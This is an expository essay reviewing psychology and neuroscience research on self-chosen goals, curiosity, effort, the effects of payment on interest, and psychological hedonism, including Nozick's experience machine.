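Children at play provide some evidence about self-chosen goals. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. Some pencils on a wall were within easy reach, and others were so high that a child had to jump for them. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to play a game to get a pencil tended to jump for a high one. In a similar experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children told to get the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those told to play followed the spiral.

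The playing children efficiently pursued a goal they had just invented, although their choices were poor if we count only pencils and stickers. Adults also pursue goals they invent. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who holds the record for visiting the most pubs, at 46,495.

On the goal-centred view, goals come first and rewards follow from them. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that goals also determine which situations a person distinguishes. A man who wants only to reach the park can treat every route there as the same. If he also wants coffee, he has to distinguish the routes that pass his favourite café from those that don't. This resembles Aronowitz's point that how Masha divides up her lunches reflects her values. If Amir and colleagues are right, a modeller can't first describe the man's world and then add his rewards, because the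 description already depends on his goals.

The goal-centred view also faces the regress that de Font-Reaulx described. If reward is just progress towards a goal, saying that people learn their goals from reward is circular, as Juechems and Summerfield admit. They say they don't know how people arrive at their goals, but they suggest that simple needs lead to more complex goals, that others come from friends and advertisers, and that the choice is probably partly arbitrary.

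Gershman tries to break the circle with a higher-level rule, which he calls a *subjective function*. A person chooses a goal, and the goal fixes the reward function, with 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. The subjective function decides which goal to choose. Gershman proposes that people pick goals that they expect to bring positive prediction errors. For a goal $g$, the attraction is

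$$U_g = V_g - \hat{V}_g$$

where $V_g$ is the value the person would really get by pursuing the goal and $\hat{V}_g$ is her present estimate of it. Imagine a woman choosing a crossword. If she rates a fairly hard one at 0.3 and would in fact get 0.8, its attraction is 0.5. A children's crossword has an attraction of 1 − 1 = 0, and one in a language she can't read has an attraction of 0 − 0 = 0. Once she has mastered puzzles like the hard one, her estimate rises to 0.8 and it no longer attracts her. This would explain why people who have solved a maze don't stay at the exit to enjoy having solved it.

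It also explains why people can't make themselves happy by declaring everything a success. A man could make breathing his goal and reach it about 20,000 times a day, but he would fully expect to succeed each time, so his prediction errors would be zero.

It is odd to expect to do better than one expects. If the woman can foresee that the crossword will go well, she should raise her estimate immediately, and the crossword will lose its attraction. Gershman avoids this mathematically by keeping the estimate fixed, or letting it change only slowly, while she chooses. Perhaps she knows from experience that she tends to improve at new kinds of puzzle, but not how well she will do at this one. He cites experiments in which people preferred tasks they were getting better at, and others in which they preferred rising payments to falling ones even when the rising payments totalled less. These results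 fit his theory, but he says that it does not yet predict in detail which goals people will choose, and that nobody has shown that dopamine affects the choice.

The subjective function must also come from somewhere. If it evolved, the explanation is no longer circular, but then people have at least one reward function that they didn't choose.

Rigoli starts from innate rewards and asks how learning adds to them. In one example he gives, John Parkinson and colleagues (2005) taught rats that a cue predicted sugar water, then put them off the sugar water by pairing it with a drug that made them ill. When the rats were later given a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it. Since they no longer wanted the sugar water, Rigoli concludes that they had come to value the cue itself. A more cautious reading is that the cue had come to reinforce whatever behaviour preceded it, which doesn't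 require the rats to want anything. On either reading, a neutral cue had become a reward and remained one after the sugar water lost its value.

Rigoli's other process is imitation, in which one person adopts another's goal. A boy may want to play the trumpet because his sister does, and still want to after she has given up. Together, these processes could stop the regress, because experience and other people would add new goals that no longer depend on the innate ones. But Rigoli's account doesn't yet explain most of the steps from a simple goal, such as a cue for sugar, to a complex one, such as a career in law.

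### Maximising a reward one has chosen

If a person can choose what counts as reward, it may seem that he can't fail to maximise it. A man who tries to run a marathon and collapses after ten miles could say later that he had only meant to run ten. If the goal can change after the result is known, the claim that he maximises reward is as empty as it was when a modeller could pick the reward function after seeing the behaviour.

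The claim can be tested once the goal is fixed. Masters wanted to visit as many pubs as possible, so anyone could check whether he wasted evenings going back to the same ones. Gershman calls the efficient pursuit of any given goal *conditional rationality*. People often fall short of it, but they can also achieve it while pursuing a bad goal. In a study by Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris, people efficiently pursued goals that had been rewarded before, even when this led to a worse result overall.

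A defender of the broader claim could say that people maximise whatever governs their choice of goals. Gershman concedes that a modeller can always rewrite his two-level scheme as an ordinary decision problem with a single fixed reward function, by including the person's current goal in the description of her state. Because this is always possible, the rewriting is informative only if someone specifies the higher-level function in advance and it predicts which goals people adopt. Gershman's proposal is specific enough to test in this way.

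People's freedom to choose their rewards is also limited. A thirsty man can decide to cross a desert, but he can't make thirst feel like success. Even Molinaro and Collins's volunteers, who only had to treat a fractal as a success, learned less well when the fractals kept changing. A person's reward function therefore seems to have a part she can't choose and a part she can change with effort. It makes sense to ask how well she satisfies the fixed part, and how well she pursues a goal while she holds it. But her goals keep changing over her life, so unless something fixed governs those changes, it makes much less sense to ask whether she maximises reward over the whole of it.

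A person who wanted only the reward of reaching goals would have no reason to prefer one goal to another that was equally surprising and satisfying to reach. A mother who wanted only this reward would be willing to give up bringing up her daughter for a long series of crosswords, if the crosswords were as satisfying. Most mothers would refuse, which suggests that they care about their daughters and not just about having a goal to reach.

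## Experiments on curiosity, effort and payment

People will pay to hear the result of a lottery a few seconds early, and some choose a hard puzzle over an easy one when neither pays anything. If reward is measured in the usual way, as money or comfort, they are giving it up for nothing. People who think humans maximise reward reply that knowledge and mastery are rewarding in themselves. That may be true, but it explains little unless someone can predict what kind of knowledge is rewarding, and how much.

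### Paying to know early

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two monkeys choose between two coloured targets on a screen. A few seconds after each choice, the monkey received a large or a small drink of water, each equally likely whichever colour it had chosen. One colour first brought up a shape that showed which drink was coming, and the other brought up a meaningless shape. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other chose it almost always.

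The monkeys might have used the warning to prepare for the water, for instance by tensing their cheeks to swish it around more pleasantly. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a version in which a second shape always revealed the size of the drink well before it came, so the monkeys chose only whether to find out at once or slightly later. They still chose to find out at once, and they switched to the other colour after the experimenters swapped what the colours meant.

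The researchers also recorded from 47 presumed dopamine neurons. These neurons fired more for a target that led to information than for one that didn't, although both yielded the same amount of water on average. If the neurons had signalled only errors in predicting water, they should have responded equally to both targets. The same neurons also responded to news about the water itself.

The monkeys need not have valued knowledge as such. Suppose that seeing the shape for a large drink is worth 10 to a monkey, seeing the shape for a small drink is worth 2, and seeing a meaningless shape is worth 5. The informative colour is then worth

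$$(0.5 \times 10) + (0.5 \times 2) = 6$$

This is more than 5 because good news raises the monkey's hopes more than bad news lowers them. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out this kind of explanation.

People make similar choices with money. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) gave 40 people a series of lotteries that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal chances. During an 18-second wait, each person watched five cards turn over. They could choose cards whose colours revealed the result or cards whose colours meant nothing, and they knew their choice could not change the result. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only if the person won. At 3 cents, the average payout fell from 10 cents to 0.5 × 17 = 8.5 cents.

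Someone who wanted only money would never pay for the informative cards. Across all the prices, people chose them 44 per cent of the time and gave up about 2.9 per cent of their available winnings. They were as keen on information at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, so novelty probably wasn't the only reason they wanted it.

Bennett and colleagues explained these choices by proposing that people dislike prolonged uncertainty, some more than others. In a simplified version of their model, a woman minds each second of not knowing as much as losing $k$ cents. If $k$ is 0.2 and the informative cards end her uncertainty 9 seconds sooner on average, the cards are worth 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 cents to her. She will pay the 3-cent price, which costs her 1.5 cents on average, but not the 5-cent price, which costs 2.5. The full model described 37 of the 40 people better than a model in which information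 had no value of its own, but this was a weak test because people obviously wanted the information.

A stronger rival explanation is *savouring*, the pleasure of looking forward to something. According to *The value of what's to come*, early news is valuable because of the anticipation that follows it, and the surprise of hearing good news strengthens that anticipation. Both theories imply that early news matters more when the wait is longer. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* measured electrical activity at the scalp and found results consistent with either theory.

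Probably neither theory is a complete explanation. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, people paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain outcomes and 0.72 cents for information about outcomes that were already certain. About two thirds of the price can't have been for reducing uncertainty, because people paid that much even when there was none to reduce. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) asked people which of two lotteries they wanted to learn about early, although they would receive the prizes from both regardless. Some mostly wanted to know about the more uncertain lottery, and others about the one likely to bring good news.

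### Thirsty mice and magic tricks

Mice will also give up reward to know what is coming. In *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023), thirsty mice chose between two ports that gave water equally often. At one port, an odour first indicated whether water was coming. Mice chose this port on 68 per cent of trials in the 2023 preprint and on 78 per cent in the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in July 2026, according to *Wouldn’t you like to know?* (Thau, 2026). They still preferred it when it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water than the other port, a loss that Bussell and colleagues calculated to be more than half of the water the mice could expect.

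The usual wait for the water was ten seconds. When the experimenters shortened it to between one and four seconds, depending on the mouse, the preference for information disappeared. A mouse that learned no water was coming could also leave the port early, which may have been worth something to it. However, the mice that left early most often did not have a clearly stronger preference.

Bussell and colleagues imaged neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice with miniature microscopes. Some neurons responded to odours that signalled information, others to odours that signalled water, and some to both. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that the activity of about 20 per cent of the neurons differed when the mice expected information.

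This suggests that the mouse brain doesn't treat information merely as a sign of water. But the mice gave up water for information, so their brains must combine the two somewhere. The dopamine system is a plausible place, since the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to both. A defender of reward maximisation can therefore add information to the reward function as a separate term, with its value measured in microlitres of water.

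Other experiments have tested whether people will accept effort or pain to satisfy their curiosity. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, people could exert extra effort to learn the result of a lottery they couldn't change. In *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted even a high level of pain on nearly half of trials to learn the result of a coin flip early. Acute stress doesn't seem to weaken this curiosity much, according to *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*.

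In all these experiments the information was about a reward, so its appeal might have come from the money or water. This is less plausible for the secret of a magic trick. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, showed 32 hungry people films of magic tricks and pictures of food. After each one, a wheel of fortune showed their chance of winning a gamble, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and they could accept or refuse. If they won, they improved their chances of learning the secret or getting the food after the experiment. If they lost, they could expect more electric shocks.

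The more curious people were about a trick, the more willing they were to gamble, and desire for food had a similar effect. In a follow-up with 29 people, curiosity didn't noticeably change how likely they thought they were to win, so optimism doesn't explain why curious people gambled more. Lau and colleagues then scanned another 61 people, using trivia questions instead of magic tricks for about half of them. The nucleus accumbens was more active while people saw the trick, question or food if they then accepted the gamble.

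The shocks were uncomfortable but not painful. Nobody received any after the gambles, though most of the people the researchers asked had expected some. The experiment therefore shows that people will risk some discomfort for useless knowledge, but it does not show how much they would tolerate.

Lau and colleagues think that curiosity works like what Berridge and Robinson call "wanting". If they are right, people may want the answer to a question much more than they enjoy getting it.

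### Shocks in an empty room

In 2014 Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published *Just think*, a set of experiments in which people sat alone with nothing to do but think. In the best known, people first felt a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes in a bare room with a button that delivered the same shock. One man pressed it 190 times. Among those who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once.

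People in Wilson's experiments rated their time alone with their thoughts near the middle of the enjoyment scale. Kieran Fox and colleagues pointed this out in reply to the many newspapers that had reported that people would rather have electric shocks than be alone with their thoughts. If thinking were worse than a shock, one would expect lower ratings. Most people who shocked themselves also did so only a few times in 15 minutes, which suggests they weren't trying hard to escape their thoughts.

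People who shocked themselves when left to think may have been curious. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people could choose among four kinds of shock, including strong ones and ones of random strength. A large majority tried all four. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, which let them try each strength before they were left to think. In interviews, many said that they wanted to compare the shocks or suspected a trick in the set-up.

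Boredom probably matters too. Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues reported in 2016 that people gave themselves more electric shocks during a monotonous film than during a neutral one. But bored people look for things to find out, so boredom and curiosity may be hard to separate.

Wilson's result is hard to reconcile with the view that people's stated preferences are their reward function. A man who says he would pay to avoid a shock, then gives himself one without being paid to, does not seem to be following a fixed list of rewards.

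### Effort as a cost and as an attraction

Psychologists usually treat effort as something people try to avoid. In 2010 Wouter Kool and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between two decks of cards with simple number problems. In one deck the type of problem changed often, which takes more concentration, and most people came to favour the other deck. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 170 studies with 4,670 people in total, Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld found that people reported more frustration, irritation and stress the more mental effort a task required.

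People avoid effort, but they also climb mountains. In a 2018 article, Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called this the *effort paradox*. People sometimes value a thing more because it took effort, or even value the effort itself. For example, Michael Norton and colleagues found that people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, compared with 48 cents among people given the same box ready-made.

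Effort might also strengthen learning from later rewards. Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami (2019), in *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*, recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons after eye movements that required more or less effort. After the harder movement, the neurons responded more strongly to the reward and to cues that predicted it, and the monkeys learned faster which cues led to reward. The simplest prediction-error theory doesn't predict this, because a monkey that has made the harder movement expects and gets the same reward as it would after an easy one.

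If effort regularly comes before reward, effort itself may become attractive, as a cue for sugar water does. To test this, Georgia Clay and colleagues (2022) gave 121 people a memory task and used heart measurements to estimate how hard each person was trying. One group earned more for trying harder, while the other group's earnings didn't depend on effort. Everyone then chose the difficulty of a set of arithmetic problems, knowing they wouldn't be paid for solving them. The group that had been paid for effort chose harder problems. Five online experiments with 1,457 people gave reliable evidence of the same effect.

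This is good evidence for the learning claim, because reward changed what people sought in a different task after the reward had stopped. It is much weaker evidence for the aim claim. The people who chose hard problems knew they were no longer being paid for effort. Some may have guessed that the experimenters approved of effort, but they may also have come to like effort itself, as the boy in the first section came to care about his sister.

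### Payment and later interest

Edward Deci found signs in 1971 that paying people to solve puzzles can reduce their taste for puzzles, even though rewarding effort may create a taste for effort. He gave 24 students a block puzzle in three separate sessions, and in the second he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the middle of every session, Deci left the room for eight minutes while an observer timed how long each student kept working on the puzzle when they could read magazines instead.

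Between the first session and the third, the average time fell from 248 to 199 seconds among students who had earned money, and rose from 214 to 242 seconds among the others. With so few students, the difference could easily have been due to chance. But Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a similar effect in 1973 among nursery-school children who liked drawing. A week or two after the experiment, children who had agreed to draw in return for a certificate spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for children who had received no certificate and 18 per cent for those who had received one as a surprise.

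In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 studies. They measured each effect by $d$, the difference between the average rewarded person and the average unrewarded person, divided by the standard deviation. Their main results for how much people chose to do the activity later were:

| Reward | Effect on later activity ($d$) |
|---|---|
| Money or prizes for taking part | −0.40 |
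| Money or prizes for finishing a task | −0.36 |
| Money or prizes for doing it well | −0.28 |
| Praise and other positive feedback | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.40 means that the average person who got the reward later did about as much of the activity as someone ranked a third of the way up the unrewarded group. Unexpected rewards had no reliable effect. Rewards reduced how much of the activity people chose to do more than they reduced how interesting people said it was.

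Judy Cameron and David Pierce's 1994 meta-analysis of 96 studies found that rewards caused no general loss of interest. Deci and colleagues objected that it had mixed interesting tasks with boring ones. In 2001 Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce analysed the two kinds of task separately, using 145 studies. On boring tasks, rewards increased later interest. On interesting tasks, a promised reward reduced later activity if people got it merely for taking part, but a reward for reaching a definite standard did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

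The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both found that praise helps, that surprise rewards do no harm, and that promising people a prize just for doing something they already enjoy makes them do less of it afterwards. They disagree mainly about rewards for doing well. People also learn from such a reward how good they are, and those who receive only part of it learn that they fell short. The result may therefore depend on how many people in an experiment got the full amount.

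Payment can work while it lasts, even if people lose interest later. In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford reviewed 183 studies of performance at school, at work and in sport. Incentives were the better predictor of how much people did, and interest of how well they did it. A reward also has little interest to destroy when the task is dull, as with the vouchers for drug-free urine samples.

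In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people playing a game in which they tried to stop a watch at exactly five seconds. Half earned 200 yen, a little over two dollars, for each success. When everyone later played without payment, success produced much less activity in the striatum in people who had earned money than in the others. The people who had earned money were also less likely to play the game during a free period.

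Range adaptation could explain this. Suppose that stopping the watch on time is worth 1 in itself and the money adds 4. If players compare each outcome with the best one they have had in the game, someone who was paid earlier will rate an unpaid success at 1/5 = 0.2, while someone who was never paid will rate it at 1. The player who was paid should regain her interest as she gets used to playing without money. The nursery-school children were still drawing less after a week or two, so this explanation doesn't obviously fit them. They may instead have concluded that drawing is something people do for certificates. De Font-Reaulx could say that the certificate made their earlier drawing weaker evidence that drawing was worth doing.

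If a puzzle is worth 2 to a simple reward maximiser and payment adds 3, she should do more puzzles while each is worth 5, then return to her earlier level when the payment stops and each is worth 2 again. To explain why people instead do less than before, a defender of the view that humans optimise reward has to say how the payment changed the worth of the puzzle.

### What counts as an intrinsic reward

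Curiosity and mastery can be rewards in the same sense as food if people exchange them for other things at fairly stable rates, want them less once they have had enough, and prefer to have them sooner. Information meets the first condition reasonably well, since mice trade it for water and Bennett's volunteers kept buying it at similar rates. Attention may also follow the laws of reward. Heyman and Moncaleano reported in 2021 that people who had the chance to add up small numbers in their heads divided their attention according to Herrnstein's matching law, although nobody told them whether their sums were right.

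The theory becomes more useful when it says which knowledge is rewarding. One proposal is that people enjoy *learning progress*, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{progress} = \text{recent success rate} - \text{earlier success rate}$$

Different "intrinsic rewards" predict different behaviour. For example, a woman might have three games to choose from. Her success rate has risen from 95 to 96 per cent in an easy game, stayed at 50 per cent in a game of pure guesswork, and risen from 55 to 70 per cent in a difficult but learnable one. If she enjoyed progress, she would choose the difficult game and leave it once she stopped improving. If she enjoyed uncertainty, she would stay with the guesswork, and if she enjoyed success, she would play the easy game.

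In 2021, Alexandr Ten and colleagues let 382 people choose freely among four guessing games of different difficulty, one of which was impossible to learn because the answers were random. Models that included learning progress predicted people's choices best. But people also tended to leave games in which they were already doing well, whatever their progress. The theory that people seek learning progress can therefore be tested, and in this experiment it explained only part of their choices.

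Researchers can also measure the expected benefit before the choice. In *People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes*, people rated how they expected to feel on learning something and how certain they already were. Researchers used these ratings, and how useful the information would be, to predict whether people would buy it. But if we see a man press a shock button 190 times and conclude that he must have found it intrinsically rewarding, we have only redescribed the pressing without explaining it. The same is true of a reward function that a modeller writes after seeing the behaviour.

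Murayama and Hayley Jach made a similar criticism of their own field in 2024. Psychologists often say that people seek challenges because they have a need for competence, but the main evidence for this need is that people seek challenges, and the theory doesn't explain how the need leads to the behaviour. Murayama and Jach call such needs black boxes and suggest that a need for competence may be a name for patterns that arise from simpler processes. For example, a girl who notices a gap in her knowledge of chess may find it rewarding to fill, discover new gaps as she does so, and develop a lasting interest in the game without any general need for competence.

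In commentaries published with the article, some psychologists defended the broader concepts, while others welcomed the link with reward learning but wanted a fuller account of what makes information rewarding. This is a fair request, because "filling a gap is rewarding" can become a black box too. It doesn't explain why most gaps in people's knowledge, such as the number of bricks in the house next door, don't bother them.

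The psychiatrist George Ainslie takes the idea of internal reward much further. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), he argues that beliefs and stories can produce reward entirely within a person's imagination. He compares them to paper money, which keeps its value only if nobody can print it at will. A man playing patience could cheat and declare a win, but wins he can have at any moment soon lose their value, so he plays by the rules.

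Ainslie's account explains games, collections and fan clubs well. It predicts that people will prefer occasions for satisfaction that are rare and outside their control, which an experimenter could test by making wins easier to fake. But if any belief can reward its holder, and nobody else can observe the reward, almost anything a person does can count as reward-seeking.

Even a successful theory of intrinsic reward would not settle what a curious person wants. Suppose a woman has become curious about magic because learning how a trick works gives her a measurable burst of satisfaction. A plausible but false explanation would give her the same burst. If she wanted only the satisfaction, she wouldn't mind getting the false explanation, as long as she never found out it was false. Most people who ask how a trick is done would mind a good deal, because they want the true explanation.

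## Surveys, diaries and helping experiments on the pursuit of pleasure

*Psychological hedonists* hold that people want only pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake, and want everything else as a means to these. They would say that the woman who is curious about magic doesn't ultimately want the truth. Their view is the aim claim with "reward" taken to mean felt pleasure. It covers every motive of every person, so a single clear exception would refute it, even if people pursued pleasure most of the time.

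The classic objection, which Joseph Butler made in the 1720s, is that pleasure often comes from getting something one already wanted. A football supporter whose team wins is delighted only because she already cared about the result, so she must have wanted something other than the delight.

In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out a gap in this argument. The supporter may have wanted her team to win only because wins make her feel good. To refute hedonism, one has to show that she wanted the win for its own sake. Nor can the hedonist prove hedonism by showing that happy afternoons at matches with her father taught her to care about the team, because that supports only the learning claim.

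### Expected happiness and choice

One way to look for exceptions is to ask people whether they would choose the option that makes them less happy. In 2012 the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones reported how about 2,700 people in the United States answered such questions. For example, one job paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 but allowed six. People said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

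The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between questions. Expected happiness was also the best single predictor of choice. When the answers differed, people's other expectations of the options helped to explain why. Among people who expected the same happiness from an option, those who thought it would give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status or a happier family were more likely to choose it.

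The 83 per cent is weaker support for hedonism than it looks. People generally expect to be pleased when they get what they want, so a man who wants a job for his children's sake will usually expect to be happier if he gets it. The disagreements are more informative. Some may have been careless answers, but carelessness wouldn't make people favour options that were good for their families. A hedonist could still suspect that people chose purpose and status for the happiness these would bring later, and overlooked that happiness when they answered the question about it.

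These people's choices were hypothetical, so in 2014 the same economists surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training posts they wanted, in a system that would use their rankings to assign them a post. The students also said how happy they expected to be in each one. The relative weight of features such as prestige was noticeably different in their rankings than in their expected happiness. So the gap between choice and expected happiness also appears in real decisions.

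### Moods and chores

In a diary study published in 2016 by Maxime Taquet, Jordi Quoidbach and their colleagues, a phone app asked more than 28,000 people how they felt and what they were doing, over an average of 27 days. People who felt bad tended to turn next to activities that raise mood, such as sport, while those who felt good were more likely to turn to useful but unpleasant tasks, such as housework.

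Someone who always did whatever was most pleasant at the moment would not interrupt a good mood to do the washing-up. Taquet and colleagues suggest that choosing pleasant activities in a bad mood and chores in a good one may help people to give up short-term happiness for the sake of their long-term welfare. Suppose that tennis raises a woman's mood by 20 points when she is miserable but by only 2 when she is already cheerful, and that cleaning the kitchen lowers it by 5 points either way. Playing tennis when miserable and cleaning when cheerful changes her mood by a total of 20 − 5 = 15 points, while the reverse changes it by 2 − 5 = −3.

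A woman who wants a clean kitchen for its own sake, but can face cleaning it only when she is cheerful, would follow the same timetable. The diaries can't distinguish between these two women, because they record what people did and how they felt but not what they ultimately wanted. They are better evidence against the simpler view that people pursue only immediate pleasure.

### A longer trial with a milder end

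A person who wants the most pleasure over her whole life has to judge which experiences are worth repeating, and she usually relies on memory. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested how well this works. They asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand spent 60 seconds in water at 14°C. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14°C and then another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant.

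The researchers then told the students that there would be a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, though none would have done so if they had all acted to minimise their pain.

During the trials, the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Suppose that a student's discomfort stays at 8 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 6. His average discomfort in the last 30 seconds is 7, so the total for each trial is

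$$\text{short: } 60 \times 8 = 480 \qquad \text{long: } (60 \times 8) + (30 \times 7) = 690$$

But people's memories of such episodes depend mostly on the worst moment and the last one. If he averages those two, the short trial scores (8 + 8)/2 = 8 and the long one scores (8 + 6)/2 = 7, so he remembers the long trial as better.

The details fit this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, only five did. Most students knew that the long trial had lasted longer but didn't use this knowledge when choosing. When another 37 people did the experiment without the dial, 24 chose the long trial, so having to report their discomfort hadn't caused the effect.

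Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice as a mistake. No student mentioned any advantage of the long trial, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after the first minute. If they are right, the students were trying to avoid pain and did it badly. Their choices would then be evidence against the performance claim, but not against the claim that people aim at pleasure and the absence of pain.

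No discount can make the students' choice optimal, though a suitable one could with the coffee and the juice. The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more, so it is more painful at any discount.

Doctors have used the same effect. In 2003 Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman published a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor added a few minutes of milder discomfort at the end of the procedure. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. Kahneman and colleagues had noted ten years earlier that few people would agree beforehand to extra pain just to improve a memory. Yet people who have experienced both versions tend to prefer the longer one. Anyone who claims that people pursue pleasure therefore has to specify whether they mean the pleasure people feel or the pleasure they remember.

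### Reports of pleasure

These studies all depend on people's reports, because nobody can observe another person's pleasure directly. Brain scans can't replace the reports, since researchers learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people how they feel.

Reports of feelings are more trustworthy when people give them during an experience or just after it, because memory has little chance to distort them. Examples are a student turning a dial while his hand is in the water and a volunteer rating her happiness just after a gamble. But one person's 8 may be another's 5, so such ratings are most useful for comparing the same person at different times. Reports about last week can also contain memory errors, and reports about a job someone has never had are guesses.

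People's accounts of their ultimate motives are less reliable still. A student with his hand in cold water knows that it hurts, but he may not know whether he stays in the experiment for the $10, out of politeness or to avoid feeling like a coward. A mother who says that she works for her children may be flattering herself. But a hedonist can't just assume that she is, because then no report could count against hedonism. It is better to find a situation in which helping her children isn't what would give her the most pleasure, and see what she does.

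### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to write a great novel or make a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You can choose a lifetime of wonderful experiences, and once inside you won't know that they aren't real. Nozick asked whether you would plug in.

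Someone who wanted only pleasure would plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought that most people would refuse, because they want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, such as someone brave or kind, and a person floating in a tank is neither.

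Nozick pointed out in 1989 that the machine could also supply the feeling of being in touch with reality, so enjoyment of that feeling would not explain why people refuse. He added that few parents would wish their child a happy life that depended on deceptions, for example one in which her partner secretly had other lovers and her friends sneered at her work behind her back. She would be happy because she believed that her partner loved her, but she wanted this to be true. This version of Butler's objection goes further than the football example, because the person could have all the pleasure without the thing that she wanted.

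Most people say that they would refuse. When Weijers put Nozick's scenario to 79 students, 66 preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). But about a third of those who refused seemed to reject part of the story, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. For example, some people worry that the machine will break down, although it works perfectly in the scenario.

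Others refuse because of their responsibilities, although Nozick said that everyone else could plug in too. In a survey by Guido Löhr, one philosopher's reason was "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Philosophers often discount such answers because they use the machine to test whether pleasure is the only thing that is *good for* the person who has it, and duties to others are a separate matter. But psychological hedonism is a claim about what people want, so such answers are the right sort of evidence for testing it.

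### Starting inside the machine

People answer differently if they imagine they are already in the machine. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked American undergraduates to suppose that their lives so far had been a simulation and that they could now leave it. 87 per cent preferred to stay when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and half did when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. In another version he told students only that real life would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent preferred to stay.

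Writers sometimes exaggerate the effect of reversing the story by comparing the 84 per cent of Weijers's students who preferred reality with the 13 per cent of De Brigard's who did. The 13 per cent were three students out of 24, and their alternative to the machine was prison. The Monaco result is more informative, because half of those students turned down reality even though it would presumably have given them a good deal of pleasure too.

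De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer things as they are. If people would refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it, their refusal to enter doesn't show that they value reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may be avoiding risk, and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find fulfilment there.

This is a good objection to Nozick's explanation, but it doesn't defend psychological hedonism. A woman who refuses a lifetime of bliss to keep the life she has puts something ahead of pleasure, even if it is familiarity rather than reality. Hedonists could call her refusal a mistake, like the choice of the longer cold-water trial. But the students remembered that trial as less painful, whereas she may accept that the machine would be more pleasant.

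Perhaps she refuses because the thought of plugging in distresses her. Nozick told his readers to ignore a few moments of distress, but people who put off going to the dentist show how hard that can be. She would then be pursuing comfort over the next few minutes and giving up a lifetime's pleasure. That may explain some refusals, but people tracked by a phone app quite often do housework when they are in a good mood, so a little unpleasantness doesn't usually decide what they do.

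The philosopher Matthew Silverstein offers another defence, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that his argument assumes psychological hedonism and so can't be used to support it. Even if pleasure did give people this desire, they may now want contact with reality for its own sake.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. About 55 per cent of 82 students said Boris should choose the machine for his own good. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recruited online chose reality for Boris.

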